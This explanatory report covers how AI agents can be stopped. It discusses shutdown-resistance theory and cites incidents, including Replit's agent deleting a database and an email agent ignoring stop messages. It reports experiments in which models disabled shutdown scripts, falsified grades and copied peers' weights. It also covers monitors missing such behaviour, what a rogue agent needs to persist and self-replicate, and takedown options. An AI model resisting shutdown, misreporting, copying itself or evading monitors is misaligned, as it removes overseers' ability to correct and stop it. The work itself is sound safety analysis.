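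That tendency can mislead a monitor too. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors over the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four. The model kept writing that everything around it was simulated, and the monitors accepted this. OpenAI's new monitor could make the same mistake, but it also examines agents' actions, which should help.

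### Deletions in ordinary use

All of these agents were in tests, with instructions to hack something and without the commercial products' protections. An ordinary support agent is much less likely to behave like this. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running the models with the harness and instructions of Codex, its coding product, could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but the direction of the result is believable.

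Stopping an agent may well be harder in ordinary use, though. OpenAI had security staff on call and controlled almost every means of shutdown, whereas the mail-order company controls only a few and may have nobody watching. But the company usually has only one agent to stop, and the damage is more familiar.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database while Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application. He described the incident on X as it unfolded. The deletion was complete by the time he learned of it, so there was nothing left to stop. The agent claimed that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin tried restoring an earlier version and got his data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

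In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had more time to react but could not stop her agent from her phone. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their mail and other accounts. She had asked it to suggest what to delete from her inbox and wait for her approval, but it started deleting straight away. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop. It carried on, so she ran to the computer it was running on and stopped it there. By the agent's own later account, it had moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a few weeks, so most were probably recoverable.

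Yue said her inbox was so large that the harness had shortened the agent's history and dropped the instruction to wait for approval. She had been running the same set-up on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble.

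## Whether agents resist being shut down

A model resists shutdown if it does something that prevents or delays the shutdown. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her mail after she told it to stop, but this wasn't necessarily resistance, since it may not have read her messages in time. Researchers have looked for resistance in experiments, where they know exactly what the model has read. Several models resisted, in some set-ups nearly every time. Most of them stopped resisting when the researchers reworded the instructions, and people disagree about how reassuring that is.

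### Why a goal is a reason to keep running

The argument that agents will resist shutdown is older than today's agents and does not assume a survival instinct. An agent stopped halfway usually fails at its task, so staying on is useful for almost any task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that disables its own off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, calls survival an instrumental goal, meaning a step towards whatever the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. If the mail-order company's support agent has to remove all duplicate accounts, it fails if it is shut down while half of them remain.

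By the same logic, an agent has no reason to keep running once its task is finished or hopeless. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its own run after losing its target.

On this argument, an agent has one reason to resist shutdown, but other reasons may outweigh it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a critique of the case for worrying about shutdown, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent can have several goals at once, and that one of them may be to respect what people want. The argument doesn't show whether staying on serves all of the agent's goals together, because that depends on how much weight each one has.

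In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published a theorem about whether trained agents would avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They assumed that training rules out any goal that would have scored badly in training, and that all the remaining goals are equally likely. If an unfamiliar situation offers one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, an agent would achieve most of the remaining goals better by carrying on. Thorstad accepts the proof but rejects the assumption that the remaining goals are equally likely, because models generalise from what they have learned. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. That seems right, but only experiments can show how well models generalise to shutdown.

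### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the argument as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth some amount u to the human, but it is unsure what u is. Its only aim is to do what is best for the human. It moves first and has three options. One is to propose the action and wait, in which case the human can either allow it or press the off switch.

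| The robot's choice | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the human | u | u |
| Propose the action and wait | u | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the human is rational, which here means allowing the action whenever u is positive and stopping it whenever u is negative. With E standing for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, the first two options are worth:

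acting at once = E[u]

waiting = E[max(u, 0)]

Waiting can never be worse, because the human removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks both a good and a bad outcome are possible.

Suppose the support agent has found some accounts that look like duplicates. It thinks there is a 0.9 probability that they are duplicates, in which case deleting them is worth +10, and a 0.1 probability that they belong to real customers, in which case deleting them is worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. Waiting for a human, who would switch the agent off if the accounts were real, is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. So the agent leaves its off switch alone, even though it is fairly sure the accounts are duplicates.

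Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision a tenth of the time, whether or not the deletion is good. A good deletion goes ahead with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so waiting is worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 = 8.05. Acting without asking is worth 8.5, so the agent prefers that. In this example, the agent prefers to act without asking once the human's error rate is above about 5%, and many tired supervisors would make mistakes more often than that.

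The result depends heavily on how bad the agent thinks the worst outcome could be. If deleting real customers' records is worth −100 instead of −5, acting at once is worth −1, while waiting for the same fallible human is worth 7.1. An agent that takes the worst case seriously will therefore accept a good deal of human error. But the calculation uses the agent's own estimates. If the agent is certain that the deletion is right, it will act alone whenever there is any chance of human error. The support agent matched names too loosely, and would probably have been confident in its matches.

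Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes overrule a person. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Their calculations assume that people mostly err when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls that assumption typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot holds.

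The robot also has to treat a shutdown as information. If it sees a shutdown as random, waiting never beats the better of its other two options. Developers don't build language models to maximise an estimate of what is good for people, so the game can't be used to predict how often a real model will resist. But it does show that an agent can sincerely try to help and still have a reason to bypass its supervisor.

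### Agents that do not care how long they run

The main alternative is to design an agent that is indifferent to shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues tried this in 2015 by adding a term to the agent's goal. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that attempt was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown or to keep the switch working.

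The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a more general version of the difficulty, which Thorstad sets out. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and will try to cause its shutdown if it prefers the outcome of being shut down. Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that the agent cares only about outcomes, and not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button to reach them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change what an agent prefers, both because the agent may care about obeying and because the request is a warning that something may be wrong. Thorstad is right that the theorem leaves this out. The off-switch game requires roughly this responsiveness to requests from the robot, but nobody can yet guarantee it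 in a trained model.

Thornley's own solution is an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length. It tries to do well in whatever time it gets and does not care how much time that is, so it has no reason to spend effort or take risks to stay on. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave like this in grid worlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. Stepping on a certain square postpones the agent's shutdown. They scored the agents on two measures:

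neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

usefulness = the average share of the coins obtainable in the time the agent had

When there are two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent gets each one half of the time, about 0.47 if it gets the longer one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always gets the same one. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

This measure of usefulness ignores what an agent loses by not prolonging the game, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always prolongs the game and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent prolongs it half of the time and collects 50.5 on average, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and it grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Indifference to being cut off after one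 hour would be a defect in a support agent that needs three hours to finish a job.

In these games, the neutral agent still postpones its shutdown half the time, since it loses nothing by doing so. The results are encouraging for such a simple setting, but an agent in a grid world is very different from a language model with access to a company's servers.

### Shutting a model down in the middle of a task

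Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran what Thorstad describes as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models maths problems to solve on a computer where the models could run commands. After each problem, the model ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

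In one version of the test, a shutdown would interrupt the models' task, and nobody had asked them to allow it. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when they told the model that this instruction had priority over all others.

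A Google DeepMind team led by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. Thorstad reports that the team added an explanation of how to comply to the strengthened instruction, telling the models to keep asking for the next problem. Resistance disappeared in all three leading models they tested. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is when one would most expect a survival drive to appear.

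A small independent replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, supports this finding. Even with an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o4-mini interfered with it in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With DeepMind's wording, the model interfered in none of 100 runs.

These results are good evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, at least in these models. They don't refute the older argument, which doesn't assume such a drive. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish maths problems is doing what Russell's coffee robot does. Palisade is unsure of the cause. Turner's report for Live Science, *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, quotes its researchers as saying it is "not ideal" that nobody has robust explanations for such behaviour.

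For someone trying to stop an agent, its motive matters less than whether better wording reliably prevents resistance. The tests with clear wording suggest it often does. But the deployer has to write the right instruction before anything goes wrong and anticipate how a shutdown might conflict with the task. Grok 4's results show how much can depend on phrasing. Even if an agent never resists in 100 runs, its true rate of resistance could be as high as about 3%. At a rate of 2%, a company that stops 5,000 instances a year would see 100 of them resist.

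Thorstad thinks the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophic risks, partly because it used a single task and nothing harmful depended on the outcome. This objection is weaker if the question is whether an ordinary agent will stop when told to, because most agents are doing a mundane task when somebody wants to stop them.

### Prompts that stress the goal

Other early reports of resistance came from tests in which researchers pushed the model hard towards a goal. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o1 had attempted to escape when it believed it was about to be shut down. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this happened in a small percentage of cases, after a prompt that strongly urged the model to achieve its goal at all costs. In 2025 Anthropic published the best-known case, in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional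 supervisor who planned to shut it down.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published research suggesting that the wording of the prompts largely explains such results (described in Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Fortune). The prompts in the earlier experiments had stressed the importance of achieving the original goal. When the DeepMind team left that language out, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. The team noted that companies almost never use such language in their prompts.

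In a later Google study, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in the code that Google's alignment researchers use, with opportunities to pursue aims of their own. The models did not scheme without prompting, but some schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal. The models rarely suspected a test, which makes the result more credible than one from a test set in a fictional company. However, Google was testing its own models, and the opportunities were not limited to avoiding shutdown.

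Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that a support agent with an ordinary prompt will not scheme to avoid being shut down. They are less reassuring about agents whose deployers urge them to keep going. A user who writes "do not stop until this is finished, whatever happens" may not realise that this instruction could affect how the agent responds to a shutdown.

### Models that protect other models

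In the spring of 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reported a different kind of resistance, which they call peer preservation, in which one model protects another. Their first study covered seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5. All eight showed the behaviour to some degree.

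*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, describes the set-up, in which the model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain. The model reads a memory file recording 47 rounds of trust games it played with another AI agent over the past four weeks. In one version the other agent cooperated and has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. In the others its score is 5.2 or 2.1. The model then gets a routine task, such as grading the other agent's answers or clearing files from an old server, with no instruction to protect anything. It can work out from the company's documents that a grade below the threshold will shut the other agent down, or that the server holds the other agent's weights.

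The researchers recorded whether the model inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown setting, copied the weights to another server, or behaved differently when it appeared to be unmonitored. Some models tend to give high grades anyway, so the researchers subtracted the rate of inflated grades in a version of the task that did not mention shutdown.

Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), a paper on systems that combine several models, describes GPT-5.2's behaviour as moderate, with misreported scores and altered settings but no copying of weights. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly. It called the shutdown unethical, argued that the other agent deserved an appeals process, and sometimes tried to dissuade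 the user. Models also protected peers that had been uncooperative, though less often.

An open refusal is much easier to deal with than a falsified grade, because the company knows it has to find someone else to do the job. Counting both as "peer preservation" hides that difference.

The researchers also ran the file tasks in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, harnesses that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the weights there too. The tests were not fully realistic, because the file that supposedly held the weights was almost entirely zeros. Agents inspected the file and found this in 16 instances, but the researchers saw no major change in their behaviour. In another variant the model could save either its peer's weights or a human colleague's files. In one run Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer transactions that the company was legally required to keep, presumably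 to make room.

### How mentioning a peer affects self-preservation

The presence of a peer also made most models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it had no information about another agent, and in an average of 31% when it had such information. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning was that its own shutdown would leave its peer without a partner.

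*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang, ICML 2026) found a larger effect in a separate experiment. Four models faced decisions about shutdown under three conditions: evaluating themselves with no mention of a peer, evaluating themselves with a peer mentioned, and evaluating the peer.

| Model | Self-preservation, no peer mentioned | Self-preservation, peer mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 43% |
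| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 83% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The other two models were Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Yang sorts the four models' behaviour into three profiles: strategically overriding the shutdown, refusing on principle, and complying fully.

The low figures in the middle column fit DeepMind's finding that models rarely preserve themselves without being pushed. The figures on the right complicate that finding, because those prompts mentioned another agent but didn't demand that the model achieve a goal at all costs. Companies increasingly have several agents working together, so the agents' prompts and memory files routinely mention other agents. If a small change in wording can eliminate resistance, another can restore it, and a deployer will not always know which effect a change has had.

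### Song's reply, and what it leaves open

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team did not stress the importance of the assigned task or goal in its prompts. If so, DeepMind's explanation for the earlier results does not apply to hers.

Her reply is correct but incomplete, because the prompts were not neutral. By default, the researchers added a passage to every task, which the follow-up reproduces. In it, they told the models to keep working until they had no further actions to take and not to end the session before completing the task. They also told the models that they could not ask for clarification and did not need permission. The researchers included the passage to improve the models' use of tools. They evidently recognised the problem, because the follow-up includes a run without the passage.

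When a model was asked to grade another agent, finishing the task properly meant giving the accurate grade, so a model that cared only about its task would have let the other agent be shut down. This is the main difference from the Palisade experiment, where a model had to avoid shutdown to finish its maths problems. Confusion between two instructions explains the Palisade results quite well, but it does not explain why a model would falsify the report it was asked to write.

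The passage may still have encouraged initiative, and the memory file may have mattered more. A model that reads about 47 rounds of trust games, then a document implying that its partner is about to be deleted, could easily take this as the start of a story about loyalty. Song's team lists role-playing as a possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve the partner. Song says the team doesn't know which explanation is right, and that the practical implications are the same for all of them.

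A model might falsify a report because an odd memory file prompted it to role-play, or because it has a general motive to protect other models. The reason makes no difference to a company that has already found a falsified report, but it affects how much a company should worry beforehand, since such role-playing should be rarer in ordinary work than a general motive. The experiments show that models can behave this way without being asked to, but they provide much less evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

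Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or early 2026 and are older than the best ones on sale in December 2026. More recent evidence is reassuring but less direct. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay written in November for the research group Anima Labs, reports that newer models express significantly less aversion to being retired than older ones, especially older Claude models. Starlight is not entirely happy about this and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. What a model writes about its retirement also may not predict what it does when a shutdown interrupts its work.

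### Switches within the agent's reach

In both the Palisade and the Berkeley experiments, the researchers gave the models a way to interfere with shutdown, because otherwise the experiments could not have shown whether they would. The maths-solving models could run commands on the same computer as the shutdown script, and the models at OpenBrain had a tool for editing the file that controlled shutdowns.

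Gemini 3 Flash disabled a shutdown in 99.7% of trials, but in those trials it could edit the shutdown setting. Rejecting a model's API key works whether or not the model is willing to comply. A high resistance rate is therefore a reason to put the shutdown control out of the agent's reach, but it is not evidence that such a control would fail.

Many real agents, including coding agents that run with their engineer's permissions, are in the same position as the models in the experiments. A deployer can check by logging in with the agent's account and trying to change the shutdown mechanism. If the change succeeds, the deployer should not rely on the agent to leave the mechanism alone. An agent inclined to resist could also act before anyone tries to stop it, for instance by copying itself to another machine.

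Even if an agent cannot interfere with its off switch, a person has to decide to use it, and that person's information may come from another model, as it now does at OpenAI. Yang warns that AI monitors may not remain neutral, and Kahn makes a similar point about companies that use one agent to assess the work of others. If a monitor reports that a misbehaving agent is behaving well, nobody will use the switch, even though it works. Nobody has shown this happening outside experiments. A deployer can partly guard against it with fixed rules that don't involve a model, such as a cap on deletions.

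## Agents that no known operator can switch off

Every control described so far belongs to somebody who might agree to use it. OpenAI took twelve days to stop its agents in July 2026, but it wanted to stop them and had the means. There may be nobody willing and able to stop an agent if it runs on downloaded weights, if its operator refuses to stop it or is unknown, abroad or dead, or if it can copy itself and pay for its own computing.

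Some of these situations are already common and some are still hypothetical. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that none has fully escaped.

### What a developer can do after releasing weights

The developer of an open-weight model can take the files off its own site and ask Hugging Face and the cloud firms to remove theirs. It can also publish a warning or a corrected version, and sue people who break the licence, if it can find them. These steps reduce the number of new users and probably reach most businesses, which have no reason to keep running a model with a known fault. But they don't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Running the weights doesn't send the developer any signal, so the developer can't see who is using them, install a fix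 or switch them off.

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People who had already downloaded it put copies back online.

Safeguards trained into the model don't help much either. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, users can remove these safeguards quickly and cheaply, though some countermeasures look promising. The institute put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. On those figures, if a developer keeps a model with a dangerous ability on its own servers, people will be able to download one with the same ability in less than a year.

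On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of the frameworks, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. A developer can cut off a reseller's account once it has identified the account, but it has no equivalent way to cut off access to open models.

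In the same warning, the NCSC reported that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Companies can therefore often keep out an agent even if nobody can switch it off, though the NCSC cautions that future frameworks may be quieter.

### Operators who refuse or cannot be found

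Suppose the agent that deleted the mail-order company's 6,000 customer records had belonged to a stranger. The company could have locked the agent out that same evening, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI's agents, but it would have needed help from someone closer to the agent's source to stop it.

Who can stop a stranger's agent depends on what the stranger is using. If it is a commercial model, the usual controls still work, such as restricting access to the API, an example given by Feldgoise and colleagues. If the stranger has put an open-weight model on a rented server, the hosting firm can shut the server down. If the model is on a computer in the stranger's home, stopping it requires an internet provider willing to cut the connection or police with a warrant. An attacker can also route traffic through other people's machines, in which case the targeted company's first complaint will go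 to the owner of one of those machines, who is also a victim.

Shutting down an agent takes longer when it is hosted abroad, because a court order in one country doesn't bind a hosting firm in another. The police have to ask their counterparts there for help, who may take months or decline. Some hosting firms make a business of ignoring complaints.

Not knowing who is responsible for an attack can delay the rest of the response. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it. Hugging Face took days to learn whose agents had attacked it, even though OpenAI was cooperative and was investigating from its own side.

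If an agent's operator dies or loses interest, the agent usually stops when the payment card expires and the hosting firm shuts down the server. An agent with its own income could keep running. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI, designed to find funding and pay its own server costs, that does some harm years after its owner's death. The paper suggests that a court might "arrest" such an agent as it would a ship with an absent owner, but this would still require someone to find the server.

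### What an agent needs to keep going

To persist without an operator's help, an agent needs hardware, money or stolen computing, continued access to its machines, and not to be noticed.

The hardware a model needs depends on its size. The largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and run only in data centres. A stolen copy could therefore run in relatively few places, and governments could narrow the search by tracking where high-end chips are. Small models can run in many more places. Anthropic's researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly.

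An agent that rents computing power has to earn or steal money and get past the seller's identity checks. One that takes over other people's machines avoids both problems but can lose a machine whenever its owner updates or replaces it. Server owners tend to notice unexplained bills and traffic, but a household is less likely to notice that its TV box has become slow.

It is hard for a single copy to keep meeting all four needs. Suppose it has a 90% chance of meeting each one in any given month, and that the chances are independent. It then has a 0.9⁴ = 66% chance of lasting a month, and a 0.9⁴⁸ = 0.6% chance of lasting a year. If 1,000 copies start out, and their fates are also independent, the chance that at least one is still running after a year is about 99.8%. Real copies are not independent, since one security update can close the same hole on every machine, but the better odds that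 come with numbers are why researchers worry so much about copying.

In November 2024, METR modelled the threat from AI agents that replicate and acquire resources without human control. It concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters of computers run by agents with expert-level hacking skills. Its researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents were likely to reach a dangerous scale, which they put at the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 data-centre chips.

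### What tests of self-copying have found

The UK AI Security Institute measures the skills a model needs to replicate itself with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. The institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate unless somebody told them to.

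Those results are now old. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents evidently managed to keep access to real systems, which is not the same as copying themselves. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown experiments, found the same year that models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help.

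Anthropic's experiments in October 2026 went furthest with cheap hardware. The researchers simulated a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and planted a self-copying AI program on one, which had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much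 as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes him pointing out that Anthropic's own testing software launched the programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He is right that the experiment doesn't show whether a model would start copying itself unprompted or could get into a well-protected device. But a malicious person can give an open-weight model the same instruction, and many cheap devices are badly protected. The experiment is better evidence of what someone could soon do with a small model than of whether models would escape on their own.

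Zhou and Freeman expect such a program to spread slowly, with the number of affected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would go from one device to a million in 60 days. To stop the number growing, people would have to clean about 21% of the affected devices every day.

### Blocking hosts and payments

Most agents with a missing or hostile operator will run on commercial servers, and the firm that owns the servers can stop them once it is convinced that the complaint is genuine. The agent or its operator may then open an account with another firm. Cloud providers can make this harder by sharing the payment details and identity documents used for accounts they have closed. They can also recognise an exact copy of a known weights file by its digital fingerprint, although changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. Customers' privacy limits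 how much providers can look at and share. Identity checks are worth having, but getting past them is one of the skills RepliBench tests.

Banks and card companies can cut off an agent's money. The firms behind the main dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can too, because they can freeze individual holdings. Nobody can freeze bitcoin this way, though an exchange can refuse to convert it. Cutting off money works best against an agent that rents its computing, but it does nothing to one that runs on other people's TV boxes. In that case, internet providers can block the traffic, and someone has to tell the owners, who then have to reset the devices or throw them away.

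### What botnet takedowns achieved

Police and technology companies have spent years trying to stop botnets, which pose a similar problem. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The table lists five of the best-known attempts to stop one, with estimates of each botnet's size.

| Botnet | Infected machines | Action against it | What happened next |
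|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Millions at its peak | From 2009, an industry group took over the web addresses from which it fetched orders | The attackers abandoned it, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later |
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million | In 2014, police in several countries took control of the network | A new version appeared within about six weeks |
| TrickBot | More than 1 million over four years | In 2020, Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified | It kept operating |
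| Emotet | 1.6 million in under ten months | In 2021, police seized its servers and used them to send out an update that removed the program | It returned after about ten months |
| Qakbot | 700,000 | In 2023, the FBI redirected its traffic and removed the program from infected machines | New attacks began within four months |

In four of the five cases, the botnet survived or came back in some form, though famous cases are not a random sample. TrickBot's machines helped to rebuild Emotet. The operations did disrupt the botnets for a time, and the revived networks were often smaller. By March 2022 researchers had counted about 130,000 machines in the new Emotet. The operators were often beyond the reach of law enforcement. In 2014 US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running GameOver Zeus, but nobody has arrested him.

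Takedowns usually work by cutting infected machines off from whoever controls them. The machines stay infected but receive no orders. A self-copying agent needs no orders, so this method would not stop it, and people would have to clean the machines one by one. The Conficker worm suggests how slow that is. Hadi Asghari and colleagues studied its decline in 2015 and found that national centres for helping people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Even if defenders removed a program from 99% of a million devices, it would be back on a million in about 20 days if it again doubled every three days.

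But an AI model is much larger than a normal computer worm. If each working copy needed 15 TV boxes, a network as large as Emotet's could run only about 107,000 copies, all slow. Moving gigabytes of weights between devices is also easier to notice than moving a small program.

### Network-wide measures

If an agent had spread across the world and threatened catastrophe, governments might consider much more drastic steps. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States could conceivably take quickly and alone. He sets aside more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would be better whenever the targets are known.

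The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people also depend on. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, which seems to understate the problems.

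Shutting down the internet is less destructive but also hard, because it was built to survive the loss of its parts. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The companies that run the internet's main networks could all withdraw the routes they announce to one another. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.

Governments could shut down the 13 root servers behind the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them are based in the United States, which makes the servers a relatively practical target. Most lookups would keep working for about a day because other servers keep copies of the records. But software can use numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown might have little effect on the AI.

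Physically disconnecting the whole internet is infeasible because it has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in operation or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Even then, agents already on infected machines would keep running, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

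Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. One type would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the AI needs, and another would find the AI and delete it. He thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built such a tool for this purpose. A tool constrained enough to stay under human control might be too constrained to defeat the rogue AI, although it could run on whole data centres while the AI had to use whatever machines it could find.

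He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, that countries should agree on their response beforehand, and that prevention matters most. The AI he considers is far more capable than a small model running on TV boxes. The small model might well stop working without domain names, but no government would turn off the internet to stop it.

### Agent identifiers and registries

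In less dramatic cases, it is more useful to know whom to contact about an agent. To help with this, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, much as every aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. The identifier would lead to information about the instance, such as which system it belongs to, who deployed it, its safety certificates and any incidents it has been involved in.

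Suppose a travel agency's AI agent malfunctions and sends a mail-order company thousands of requests an hour. If the agent presents an identifier with each request, the company can look it up in a register, find the travel agency's emergency contact and ask the agency to stop that one instance. The public entry need not name a person, because the registrar can hold the name and release it to the police or a court.

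Leibo and colleagues call this quality addressability, and suggest either registration with a trusted authority or a cryptographic address. A cryptographic address can prove that two actions came from the holder of the same secret key. It doesn't identify the holder unless someone has linked the key to a person or company, so it would help a victim recognise a returning agent more than it would help anyone stop it.

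Identifiers should work well for agents whose operators have forgotten them or made a mistake. But a hostile operator will leave the identifier out, copy somebody else's or register under a false name. Even an honest operator's agents may lack identifiers. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by unintended routes, so a label added at the company's normal network exit would probably have been missing from their traffic.

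Websites, banks and cloud firms could refuse agents that have no valid identifier, or give them very limited access. That would make it harder for a hostile agent to rent a server or open an account, unless it can pass for a human customer. It would not affect an agent that breaks into systems instead of requesting access.

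## Government orders to shut a model down, and their costs

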